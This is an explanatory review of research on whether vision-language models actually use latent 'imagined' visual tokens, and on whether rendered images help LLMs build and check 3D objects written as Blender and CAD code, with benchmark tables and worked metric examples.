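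The vectors also contained little information about the image. Vectors at the same position were nearly identical for very different questions, and they became more similar as the model generated more of them. Li and colleagues then wrote 30 new questions about the regions that Monet's vectors were supposed to describe. Monet scored 76.7% with the image, but given the vectors without the image, it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

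A model might ignore its own vectors because they are poor, but use good ones if it had them. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues tested this in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), using LVR, Monet and two other systems, ILVR and LanteRn. They computed ideal vectors from the correct region of each image, following each system's training procedure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on VisCoT, the main source of training data for all the systems except ILVR.

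| Vectors in the latent span | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Ideal | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |
| From an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |

Ideal vectors raised LVR's score by four points, but removing the vectors raised it by five. Viveiros and colleagues also ran tests on V* and part of BLINK, and they tested LanteRn and Monet at two stages of training. On every benchmark, each version had at least one kind of replacement that did not significantly lower its score. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) separately reports that LVR scored 72.0% on V* whether it used its own vectors, adversarial ones or zeros.

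Filling the span with zeros did lower the score of an earlier stage of Monet on VisCoT, from 76% to 41%, but filling it with vectors from an unrelated image gave 75%. The zeros evidently disrupted the model, but it did not need vectors from the right image.

### Why the models ignore them

Viveiros and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training data. In most examples, the latent tokens stand for a close-up of something already visible in the original image, so the model can learn to answer without them. To check this, they trained a version of LanteRn with blank placeholders instead of vectors, and it scored 79%, the same as the ordinary version with ideal vectors.

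They then covered the relevant region of the original image and trained LanteRn again, still supplying that region's vectors. The retrained model scored 75% with ideal vectors and about 60% with uninformative ones. A model can therefore learn to use latent tokens if they contain information it can't get elsewhere.

Viveiros and colleagues' other experiment is close to mental rotation. They trained a small LanteRn model on 4,000 problems, each showing two Tetris-like shapes, one a rotated copy of the other. The model had to apply the same rotation to a third shape and choose the result from four options. It answered 86% correctly with ideal vectors but only 33% with its own, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing and no better than a version trained with placeholders (34%).

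The ideal vectors appear to encode the third shape already turned, so the model only has to find the matching option. The 86% therefore shows that the model could use the result of a rotation, and the 33% shows that it could not produce one, even though the example question in the paper states the angle. The vectors it generated for different problems were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Errors also build up, because each vector becomes the input for the next. When Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR the first few ideal vectors, the vectors it generated next were closer to the ideal.

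### Separating the contents from the markers

Better training targets can make the vectors more varied, but the model may still not use them. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVH, a system designed to help the vectors work as a visual memory. Some of its targets summarise regions of the image on a 3 × 3 grid, and others represent details relevant to the question. The resulting vectors differed more between examples, with an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet.

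Guo and colleagues tested MVH, ILVR and Monet, each at two training stages, on four benchmarks. Replacing the image-like vectors with zeros, noise or constants changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. They also replaced the vectors with ones from another problem. If the vectors held visual evidence, the model should sometimes have given the answer to that other problem. It did so in 5% to 13% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance.

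They then kept the markers that open and close the latent span but removed everything between them. For each system, they looked at the questions it answered correctly with latent tokens and incorrectly without any. Most versions of MVH and ILVR answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly with the markers alone, though some of the question sets were small.

Erasing the markers' own content had a much larger effect on some versions. Average accuracy fell by 59 points in the first stage of MVH and by 65 in the first stage of ILVR, but by at most two points in the second stage of ILVR and in Monet. The large drops show that some models learned to treat the markers as a switch. They do not measure how much the markers help, because the affected models often got stuck opening one latent span after another.

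### Where the gains may come from

Much of the improvement probably comes from the training data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data without latent tokens, and its average score on the four benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 65.8%. The first training stages of ILVR, Monet and MVH raised the average to between 66.5% and 67.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for more than half of each method's gain.

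Latent tokens also give the model extra steps of computation before it answers, whatever the vectors contain. The placeholders in LanteRn provide the same number of steps, which would explain a gain of this kind. But most of the systems that Viveiros and colleagues tested did about as well when they skipped the latent tokens, so the extra steps cannot be essential to those systems' scores.

The remaining explanation is that a model may have learned to answer well after a span of tokens in a certain format, whatever their content. *CALR* (2026) reports a clear case in Render-of-Thought, a system whose vectors represent pictures of written reasoning. Its accuracy stayed at 42% to 43% when researchers replaced these vectors with ones from another problem or with a constant, but fell to 1% when they removed or randomised them. The model needed vectors of a familiar kind, but they did not have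 to relate to the problem it was solving.

Guo and colleagues looked for a more visual benefit and found that MVH and ILVR concentrated their attention on fewer parts of the image during the latent span than while answering. Making the model attend this way affected its answers, but didn't reliably help more than making it focus just as narrowly on random parts of the image.

### Putting the imagined picture into words

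Li and colleagues also built an alternative, CapImagine, which describes the imagined picture in text. They had a vision-language model put each intermediate image in Monet's training data into words, for example by describing what a close-up showed or what a drawn line revealed. They cut the data from 125,000 examples to 17,000 by removing poor ones, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest.

CapImagine scored 85.9% on V*, compared with Monet's published 83.3%. When Li and colleagues trained Monet on the same 17,000 examples, it scored 79.6%. The descriptions explain only part of CapImagine's advantage, however. A version with a single placeholder in place of each description still scored 82.7%, and it matched the full version's score on one of the high-resolution benchmarks.

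The results on STARE, a benchmark of visual simulation, are more relevant to spatial reasoning:

| STARE task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Monet | CapImagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations in two dimensions (%) | 38.4 | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| Transformations in three dimensions (%) | 28.8 | 26.5 | 35.8 |
| Perspective (%) | 23.2 | 27.2 | 25.2 |

Training with latent tokens lowered the model's scores on both kinds of transformation, while training with descriptions raised them. Words therefore worked better than image-like vectors on tasks where the vectors should have been most useful, though all the scores are low.

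Li and colleagues also tested whether CapImagine depends on its descriptions. They had another model rewrite the descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, and accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This was harsher than their test of Monet, because a false statement points to a particular wrong answer and noise does not. Guo and colleagues' transplants, which had little influence, are a fairer comparison because the vectors came from real problems with other answers.

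### Systems designed to use their vectors

Xiao and colleagues changed LVR's second stage so that training also corrects the vectors the model generates for itself. Their system, ReaLVR, averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for LVR. When they replaced the eight vectors that received the most attention from the answer, the probability of the correct answer fell by 11 percentage points, compared with 4 points for LVR. The vectors seem to matter more in ReaLVR than in LVR, but this is a narrower test than replacing all of them and measuring accuracy.

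Park and colleagues instead built a system, CVRR, that repeatedly updates the internal states at the question's words while rereading the image, then lets the image affect the answer only through those states. It scored 81.2% on V*, but only 14.0% when they replaced the final states with those from an example with a different answer. The design made some drop inevitable, so a second test, which used pairs of images with the same question, was more informative. Swapping in the states from the other image lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%, well below the 50.0% the model scored with states that contained no image information. The answers therefore followed the visual content of the states. But CVRR does not train these states to match image features, so they may not be image-like.

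*OPLD* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to passing the original test. It trained a student model to imitate the latent vectors of a teacher that also received helpful images and written reasoning. Adding noise to the student's vectors lowered its accuracy by an average of 9.3 points across four benchmarks, setting them to zero lowered it by 12.1, and replacing them with vectors from other examples lowered it by 17.9. The last drop is good evidence that the content of the student's vectors mattered, because the replacements were of a kind the model was used to.

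The student averaged 71.1% with its own vectors and scored about 59% with zeros in their place. Part of that drop probably reflects disruption, because a version trained without latent tokens scored higher, at 62.4%. The student's vectors still appear to bring a real benefit over that version, but this does not establish that they are pictorial, because the teacher's vectors could draw on the written reasoning as much as on the images.

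In *CoVA-SFT*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied latent tokens to problems stated entirely in text, such as seating arrangements, family relationships and board games. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet solve about 52,000 problems while drawing and checking diagrams, then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to produce latent tokens that matched the diagrams. The trained model averaged 38.2% on new problems, compared with 16.8% for the best system that made visible images.

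Before this training, the same Qwen model averaged 51.2% reasoning in text alone. After training, it did better only on graph problems, where its score rose from 46.5% to 62.0%. On layout problems, its score fell from 76.3% to 53.4%. Diagrams could plausibly help with graphs, since a diagram shows all the connections at once, while written reasoning must list them repeatedly. But Wu and colleagues did not report replacing the vectors, and they did not include a model trained on the same problems without them. The improvement on graphs could therefore come from practice on graph problems.

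## How a model builds a 3D object and checks it by rendering

A language model can make a 3D object by writing a program that specifies where each part goes. Software runs the program to build the object and can render it, which means drawing it from a chosen viewpoint. If the model receives the render, it has an intermediate image that it did not have to draw. A part missing from the render is either missing from the object or hidden behind something, whereas a unified model drawing a panorama may leave out a desk by mistake.

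### Placing parts in code

A voxel grid is like squared paper in 3D, with small cubes that are either filled or empty. Alam's *MineBench*, a benchmark with Minecraft-style blocks, gives a model a written request, and the model replies with the coordinates of the blocks. For an upright L, the reply would list (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0), where the third number is height. Large buildings need too many blocks to list this way, so the model can also write code with commands that place a block, a box or a line.

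Blender, a free 3D modelling program, accepts scripts in the programming language Python. A script can create boxes, cylinders and curved surfaces, give each one a size, position and angle, and then copy, mirror or cut them. Zheng and Bordes (2026), in *VoxelCodeBench*, had models use similar commands in a game engine. Their sample solution for placing a torus (a ring) above a cube comes down to this:

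```
cube    size 10 × 10 × 10               centre at (0, 0, 5)
torus   ring radius 8, tube radius 2    centre at (0, 0, 15)
```

The top of the cube is at 5 + 5 = 10. If the ring lies flat, its lowest point is at 15 − 2 = 13, so it floats three units above the cube. That is fine for a ring "above" a cube, but the same gap in a chair would leave the seat floating. The gap doesn't appear in the code and has to be calculated.

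Engineers design machine parts in computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which build an object through a series of operations. A typical series is to draw a flat outline, extend it into a solid and cut a hole in one face. Later operations refer to earlier ones, so an engineer can change a dimension and have the software rebuild the part. In *ArtisanCAD* (2026), the model writes a plan that gives each operation's purpose, its parameters, the operations it depends on and a check to run afterwards. The system then carries out the plan in CATIA, a professional CAD program.

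With any of these tools, the model has to choose sizes and positions before it can see the object. A person building a chair by hand in 3D software can drag a leg upwards until it meets the seat, but a model writing a script needs the height of the seat's underside when it sets the leg's length, and the code for the seat may be hundreds of lines away. The model could get that height by arithmetic or from something like imagery, and the finished script would look the same.

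### From script to render and back

Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, tested error correction and visual inspection separately. Together, their two procedures make up a full render-and-check loop:

1. **Write.** The model receives a description or reference pictures and writes a complete Blender script.
2. **Run.** Blender has 240 seconds to run the script. If it fails, the model receives the script and the error message and tries again.
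3. **Render.** The software draws the object from four directions, 90 degrees apart.
4. **Inspect.** The model receives its script and the renders. For objects built from a description, it looks for missing parts first, then for floating or disconnected pieces, then for wrong proportions and other faults.
5. **Revise.** If the object needs fixing, the model lists the faults in at most 100 words and rewrites the whole script.
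6. **Stop.** The loop ends when the model replies that nothing needs fixing, or after two rounds of inspection.

Each revision replaces a script that worked, so it can make the object worse. The instructions therefore tell the model to accept an object that is recognisable and complete, even if its proportions are slightly off. For objects copied from pictures, the system also restores the previous version if the new one fails to render. *ArtisanCAD* reduces the risk by having the model change individual operations in its plan instead of rewriting a long script.

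### Error messages, measurements and pictures

Suppose a model builds a chair with a seat 5 cm thick, centred at a height of 0.475 m, and legs 0.40 m long, centred at 0.20 m. None of these numbers looks wrong, but the seat doesn't touch the legs:

```
underside of seat   0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 m
top of legs         0.20  + 0.20  = 0.40 m
gap                 0.45  − 0.40  = 0.05 m
```

Blender would run this script without an error, because a floating seat is valid geometry. Blender reports an error when it can't carry out an instruction, for example because the model has used a command that doesn't exist.

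Measurements reveal the gap at once. The software can give the heights of the bottom of the seat and the top of the legs, and the difference is 5 cm. A gap of 5 mm would be just as easy to detect this way. But a measurement detects only the kind of fault it was designed for. If the heights matched but one leg stood 10 cm outside the edge of the seat, the difference would be zero.

A render shows the gap only from some viewpoints. From directly above, the seat hides both the legs and the gap. From the side, at the height of the seat, a strip of background is visible between the seat and the legs. If one metre of the chair takes up 500 pixels, the strip is 25 pixels high, but a 5 mm gap would be only two or three. The model also has to notice the strip, and Levental's experiment with black squares showed that models can badly misjudge where things are in a picture.

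Pictures are more useful for faults that nobody thought to measure. Zheng and Bordes also give sample code for a spiral staircase with eight steps, each two units higher than the last and turned a further 45 degrees. Each step is a plank 50 units long, centred on the staircase's axis, so it sticks out on both sides. The result is a stack of crossed planks instead of a staircase that winds around its centre. The number of steps, the angle and the rise all match the request, and every plank touches the next, so a program that checked only those things would find no fault. A person would probably see the problem straight away in a side view.

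### Measuring the result

The simplest measure is the share of scripts that run. Gao and colleagues count a script if it finishes without an error and produces at least one mesh, a surface made of small flat faces. A script counts even if it builds the wrong object, such as a cube instead of a lobster.

**Chamfer distance** compares the shape of the object with that of a reference object. The software samples a set of points P from one surface and a set Q from the other, finds the nearest point in the other set for each point, and averages the squared distances in both directions:

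```
CD = mean over P of min ‖p − q‖²  +  mean over Q of min ‖q − p‖²
```

Four points along a correct chair leg might be at heights of 0, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 m, and four along a short leg at 0, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 m. Only the top points differ, by 0.05 m, so the average squared distance in each direction is 0.05² / 4 = 0.000625, and the Chamfer distance is the sum of the two, 0.00125. Gao and colleagues sample 8,192 points per object, after scaling each object to fit a sphere of radius 1. For a chair 90 cm tall, that scaling would raise the distance to about 0.004. The models they tested averaged between 0.059 and 0.095, so a gap that makes the chair useless would hardly affect its score.

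**Intersection over union** (IoU) is the volume that the two objects share, divided by the volume that they cover together:

```
IoU = volume of overlap / volume of union
```

A backless chair with a seat of 40 × 40 × 5 cm and four legs of 4 × 4 × 45 cm has a volume of 8,000 + 2,880 = 10,880 cm³. If a model makes the legs only 40 cm long, the volume is 10,560 cm³, all of it inside the correct object, so the IoU is 10,560 / 10,880 = 0.97. If it instead makes the legs the right length but places each one 4 cm too far inwards, the chair is sound, but its legs no longer overlap the reference legs and the IoU falls to 8,000 / 13,760 = 0.58. The broken chair with short legs therefore scores far higher than the sound one.

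A method can also improve one measure much more than the other. In a test on underspecified requests, writing a plan first cut *ArtisanCAD*'s average Chamfer distance by a third, from 14.83 to 9.88, but raised its average IoU only from 0.632 to 0.654. These Chamfer figures are on a different scale from those of Gao and colleagues, so the two can't be compared.

**Image similarity** compares renders of the object with renders of the reference from the same viewpoints. An image encoder turns each render into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

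```
similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
```

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. The encoder responds strongly to the kind of object in an image, so a chair with a small gap may still score well, and faults hidden from every camera can't affect the score. Gao and colleagues found that the average similarity of each model's objects had a correlation of 0.964 with human preference across the 12 models. The average is therefore a good way to rank models, but the correlation doesn't show that the score can be used to pick the better of two particular chairs.

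To measure **human preference**, Gao and colleagues showed visitors to a website two objects made for the same request, in plain grey, without naming the models. Visitors could turn the objects and zoom in before voting. About 3,100 votes gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the expected share of wins for A, with ties counted as half, is:

```
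share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
```

GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1,163 and Claude Opus 4.7 has 1,006, a 157-point difference that means GPT-5.5 should win about 71% of the time. The votes cover only scripts that ran, so failed code doesn't lower a model's rating. Voters can also miss faults inside an object or errors in its exact dimensions.

### What models build in a single attempt

Gao and colleagues took 212 types of object, including crabs, dragonflies and bathroom sinks, from Infinigen, a collection of programs that generate 3D scenes. Half of the reference scripts are longer than 387 lines. The 12 models had to reproduce each object's shape, without colours or textures, from either a written description or four pictures. The table gives results for six of the models from one attempt at each object, averaged over both kinds of input. Similarity and Chamfer distance cover only the scripts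 that ran.

| Model | Scripts that ran (%) | Image similarity | Chamfer distance | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6 | 0.834 | 0.059 | 1,163 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.8 | 0.821 | 0.072 | 1,147 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.9 | 0.820 | 0.064 | 1,119 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6 | 0.817 | 0.064 | 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0 | 0.814 | 0.067 | 1,006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.2 | 0.761 | 0.095 | 799 |

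The share of scripts that run is a poor guide to spatial ability. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the most reliable code, but people preferred the objects made by Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scripts failed more than half the time. About 90% of the failures came from commands that did not match Blender 5.0, often because the models had learned an older version. With more written reasoning, the share of scripts that ran rose by about 19 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but changed by less than five points for the strongest models. Gao and colleagues attribute Flash Lite's gain largely to the model checking alternative commands.

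Even scripts that ran successfully often produced disconnected or floating parts. Gao and colleagues describe fragments from Gemini 3.1 Pro and simple floating shapes from Claude Opus 4.7, though they don't report how often this happened. For the objects they picture, the models could edit their scripts until Blender produced a mesh. Correcting errors didn't remove these faults, perhaps because a gap between parts doesn't cause an error.

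Extra reference pictures made little difference. For the six models that Gao and colleagues tested with one to four views, the image similarity of the finished objects varied by at most 0.012. The models may have guessed the unseen sides well from a single view, or they may have failed to combine the views.

Zheng and Bordes's 220 tasks are simpler, and people judged whether each object had the right shape. The table gives the percentage that did.

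| Kind of task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic shapes, patterns and symbols | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| Geometric construction, such as arches and spirals | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| Animals, vehicles, buildings and scenes | 97.5 | 89.5 |

Many different arrangements of parts will pass for a cat, but geometric shapes such as an arch leave less room for error. Success on geometric tasks was erratic. GPT-5 built a correct crescent in one task and failed on a similar one.

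GPT-5's overall figures don't support Zheng and Bordes's conclusion that working code is far easier to produce than spatially correct code, since 88.6% of its attempts produced a visible object and 87.9% had the right shape. GPT-5 also did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at combining and subtracting shapes (84.2% against 42.1%), which Zheng and Bordes suggest is because the two models have fundamentally different internal representations of 3D space. But both scored 54.5% on building single shapes from given parameters, and there were only 50 geometric tasks. GPT-5 may have understood the commands for combining shapes better.

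These benchmarks predate GPT-6 Astra, for which the evidence is mostly anecdotal. 量子位's *GPT-6要“吃掉”3D公司* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, shows a house and a hospital corridor that the model built in Blender. It also compares a swordsman GPT-6 Astra built from a reference image with one from Meshy, a specialised 3D generator. Meshy's figure had separate strands of hair and a patterned shield, while GPT-6 Astra's had hair like a helmet and a body that looked like several solids stuck together. This is a single example in an article favourable to Meshy, but the weakness is plausible because a few coordinates can specify the flat surfaces that make up most of a corridor, but not hair or a face.

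## Whether looking at renders improves the object

Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues built CADCodeVerify, an early render-and-check loop, in 2024. As *IterCAD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a vision-language model looks at a render of the part, writes questions to check the part against the request, answers them, and passes the result to the model that wrote the code. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with GPT-4.1 on 200 designs, each described once in detail and once in general terms. The finished part passed all their tests for 41% of the detailed descriptions and 63% of the general ones.

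These scores don't show whether the renders helped, because Mallis and colleagues didn't run GPT-4.1 without them. A model that receives a render also gets another chance to write the script, so any improvement in the object may come from the second attempt rather than the render.

### Scores before and after looking

Gao and colleagues tested the inspection half of their loop on five Google models. For objects whose scripts had run, they showed each model its own script and four renders, then let it accept the object or rewrite the script up to twice. The table gives the average change in similarity score and how many objects scored better or worse afterwards.

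| Model | Objects made from text | Better / worse | Objects made from pictures | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.003 | 46 / 31 | −0.006 | 36 / 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.006 | 36 / 29 | −0.008 | 32 / 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.006 | 36 / 18 | +0.013 | 40 / 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.009 | 50 / 19 | −0.006 | 34 / 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.006 | 47 / 34 | −0.009 | 21 / 36 |

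The two kinds of score are on different scales. For objects made from text, the score compares the renders with the written description and starts at about 0.17, so a gain of 0.006 is about 3 or 4%. For objects made from pictures, the score compares the renders with the reference pictures and starts at about 0.8.

Gao and colleagues argue that the losses on objects made from pictures come from the task, because these objects already score near the maximum and a revision can lower their scores more than it can raise them. But Gemini 3.5 Flash gained more on this task than any model did on the other, so losses are not inevitable.

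They also doubt the measure, because the score responds more to overall appearance than to fine geometry. A model can move a chair leg to a better place and lose points because the outline has changed. When they inspected a sample of objects whose scores had dropped, several looked better than before. They expect that a geometric measure such as Chamfer distance would show an improvement, but they give no such result.

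The models were also poor at deciding when to stop. At the first inspection, they accepted only 27 of 548 objects made from text, although their instructions were to leave recognisable, complete objects alone. They accepted 87 of 568 objects made from pictures, and Gemma 4 31B accepted 49 of those. The smaller models also broke their scripts more often while revising.

In *GATOR* (2026), an agent spends ten minutes improving an object that another model has reconstructed from photographs. In the examples, it adds missing legs to a chair and repairs the broken handle of an umbrella. Here too, the edits improved appearance but changed average geometry little on most benchmarks, and on one they slightly worsened both Chamfer distance and IoU. A repaired handle, like the gap under the chair seat, is too small a part of the surface to change an average much.

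### Another attempt without a picture

Another attempt can fix many crashed scripts without any feedback, as Gao and colleagues found. They gave 11 models the error message and up to two more tries, which raised the share of scripts that ran from about 70% to 97%. For nine of the models, they also counted how many failures a fresh attempt would have fixed without the error message. By that count, 549 of the 942 recoveries (58%) did not need the message, although comparing only the first and last scripts would have made all 942 look like the result of feedback.

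But more attempts do not necessarily improve an object's shape. Gao and colleagues also let coding agents write, run and edit scripts for 10 to 15 minutes per object. Almost all the scripts eventually ran, but on objects that both methods completed, average image similarity was 0.010 lower than after a single attempt and Chamfer distance was 0.001 higher. The instructions asked for a script that produced a mesh, so the agents had little reason to keep working on the shape once their script did that.

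Wu and colleagues trained models to improve the shape they build without ever receiving a render of it. The model receives a dimensioned engineering drawing and writes code for the part. It then rereads the drawing and its code, and either revises the code or stops, with at most four turns in all. The table compares the first turn with the last.

| Model | IoU, first turn (%) | IoU, final (%) | Mean Chamfer distance, first turn | Mean Chamfer distance, final |
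|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 91.6 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.2 | 85.1 | 1.106 | 0.856 |

A render would have to improve on these final figures to show that it helped. The task suits rereading because the drawing gives its dimensions in numbers. If the drawing gives a hole a diameter of 20 mm and the code gives it 18 mm, the model can find the mistake by comparing the two. It can't do this with a request for a crab, which gives no dimensions.

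The models also had to learn to revise. Qwen3-VL reached an IoU of 37.4% after training only on first drafts. After further training on examples of faulty code and its corrections, it reached 28.3% when allowed to revise. It improved on its first drafts only after reinforcement learning on whole sequences of revisions. An untrained model that makes its objects worse in a render-and-check loop may therefore read the renders correctly but be bad at revising code.

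### Removing the picture and keeping the loop

A better test keeps the extra attempts and removes only the picture. Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026) ran this test in *CADSmith* on 100 written requests for mechanical parts. Half were for simple shapes such as boxes and cones, a quarter for engineering parts such as brackets and gears, and a quarter for complex parts that take up to 15 operations to build.

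Claude Sonnet wrote the code. Claude Opus then judged the part from the request, the code, an image showing three views, and exact measurements, including volume, overall dimensions and number of faces. If Opus rejected the part, a model used its comments to revise the code, up to five times. In one version of the system, Opus received everything except the image. Chamfer distances are in squared millimetres.

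| Version | Scripts that ran (%) | Median Chamfer distance | Mean Chamfer distance | Median IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks | 95 | 0.55 | 28.37 | 0.81 |
| Loop without the image | 99 | 0.48 | 18.19 | 0.96 |
| Loop with the image | 100 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The median is the distance for the middle part when the parts are ranked by distance, so the image made no difference to a typical part. The mean includes every part, and a few very bad ones can raise it a lot. If 99 parts had a distance of 0.5 and one had a distance of 1,770, the median would be 0.5 and the mean 18.2. Chamfer distance also squares each error, so a surface 30 mm out of place counts 900 times as much as one 1 mm out.

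The image therefore seems to have prevented a small number of very large failures. Barkley and colleagues attribute these failures to parts with plausible measurements but the wrong shape. For example, a plate with four holes bunched at one end has the same volume, overall dimensions and number of faces as a plate with a hole in each corner, but someone who looked at the first plate would see the mistake immediately.

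Only a few parts can account for this result, because with the image, 88 of the 100 parts passed the first inspection and the other 12 needed only one or two revisions. If Sonnet wrote new first drafts for each version, some of the severe failures in the version without the image may have been due to chance.

Barkley and colleagues report that removing the image raised the mean distance for complex parts from 1.42 to 49.68 but made little difference for the rest. These figures don't quite fit the overall mean of 18.19 without the image, which implies a total distance of about 1,800. The 25 complex parts would contribute only about 1,240 of that, so at least one of the simpler parts must also have gone badly wrong without the image.

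Removing a visual check had a smaller effect in *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (2026). In this system, GPT-5.6 Sol copies a part from a picture one operation at a time. Before the system commits to an operation, the model sees a preview of the result and can reject it. Without this check, all 100 test parts still came out free of errors. But when the researchers made every extrusion 10% longer, five parts failed, compared with none with the check. Removing the constraints that tie new outlines to existing edges caused 11 parts to fail. Removing the preview also removed the retries that followed a rejection, so the five failures can't be attributed to the missing picture alone.

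Other recent systems provide less evidence about whether the pictures themselves help. According to *CADForge* (2026), mistakes built up from step to step without its review agent, but that test removed the whole reviewer, not just the pictures. *ArtisanCAD* shows its model eight views of each part, but its comparisons remove the written plan, not the views. *BlenderFORGE* (2026) presents step-by-step records of a trained model adjusting the position, shape and material of objects after looking at renders. These records show that a model can improve an object while receiving pictures, but not whether it would have done as well in the same number of steps without them.

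### Pictures against tests and measurements

Mallis and colleagues compared renders with test results as feedback. Each test is a short program that checks one property of a finished part, such as whether it is a single solid or whether a hole passes all the way through. In the basic loop, GPT-5.2 received only error messages. In other versions, it also received four renders or the results of tests it wrote itself. The table gives the percentage of parts that passed every test in a separate set used for scoring.

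| Feedback to GPT-5.2 | Detailed requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 48.0 | 69.5 |
| Error messages and renders | 48.5 | 69.5 |
| Error messages and its own tests | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Error messages, its own tests and printed measurements | 51.5 | 70.0 |

With 200 requests of each kind, GPT-5.2 gained one part from renders on the detailed requests and none on the general ones. It gained four parts on the detailed requests and five on the general ones from its own tests. Neither result is strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained much more from tests and printed measurements, rising from 58.0% to 62.5% on detailed requests and from 71.5% to 81.0% on general ones. Mallis and colleagues didn't try renders with Claude, partly because images use many tokens.

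The scoring also favours models that write tests, because they check their work with the same kind of test that later decides their score. Claude has a further advantage because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scoring tests, so the tests Claude writes while building a part may resemble the ones used to grade the part.

Still, scoring by tests agreed with people better than the alternatives did. Five people judged 125 parts, and their majority verdict was the standard. Given a random acceptable part and a random unacceptable one, the test-based score ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a vision model's rating of the renders, 67% for Chamfer distance, and 59% for a measure of similarity between image and text. But the tests are far from complete. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the tests, made a new set of deliberately faulty parts to check them, the tests missed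 21% of these parts for detailed requests and 27% for general ones.

A test can find a flaw that is hard to see in a render. Barkley and colleagues' system built the frame of a small drone with narrow gaps between the arms and the central hub. The part had an IoU of 0.985 with the reference and passed its first inspection, because the gaps were too small to stand out in the three views. The measurements didn't reveal the gaps either, since nobody had asked whether the frame was in one piece. A program that counts separate solids would have revealed them. In an example from Mallis and colleagues, a test found that two parts had not joined, and the model then made them overlap.

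*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, July 2026) compared two kinds of feedback. Seven models designed 97 simple mechanical parts, with up to three revisions each. In the analytic version, software measured the renders and reported details such as how many holes were visible and how close they were to an edge. The other version added comments from a visual critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which looked at three views. The models designing the parts received only text in both versions, so the study did not test their own ability to read a picture.

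The overall scores of the four best models fell from about 0.89 to 0.85 when the visual critic was added, but the scoring changed too. The critic's rating now counted for a fifth of the score and averaged between 0.51 and 0.63 for these models, so the total could have fallen even if the parts had been identical. The share of designs that the software could turn into a mesh is easier to compare.

| Model | Analytic critic (%) | With the visual critic (%) |
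|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 26.8 | 28.9 |

The four stronger models had almost no room to improve on this measure. The weaker ones had plenty of room, but the visual critic didn't improve their results, and GLM-4.5 produced 14 fewer usable designs with it. Many of the weak models' failures came from malformed numbers, such as a dimension of zero, which a validity check can report exactly but a picture can't show.

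de Curtò and colleagues argue that visual comments sustain improvement for longer. With the analytic critic, the four stronger models usually produced their best version in the first revision. With the visual critic, two of them usually did so in the second or third. But the critic's rating helped to decide which version counted as best. A model that follows a critic's advice will tend to please that critic, whether or not the part is better.

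### When the inspector has the builder's blind spots

The same problem arises when a model inspects its own work. A model that has wrongly learned that dragonflies have two wings may build two, look at the render and approve it. Barkley and colleagues tried to avoid this by having Opus judge code that Sonnet had written. Opus is the stronger model, but Anthropic makes both, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes. No study here compares a judge from the same family with an equally capable one from another developer.

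Gao and colleagues provide better evidence that renders contain information an inspector can use. They gave four Google models 2,508 pairs of objects that visitors to their website had voted on. Each model judged every pair twice, once from renders and once from the code alone. The table covers only pairs for which both the model and the visitor chose a winner, so guessing would score about 50%.

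| Model | Agreed with people, from renders (%) | Agreed with people, from code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

All four models could judge an object's quality to some extent from its code, but they did 8 to 12 points better from renders.

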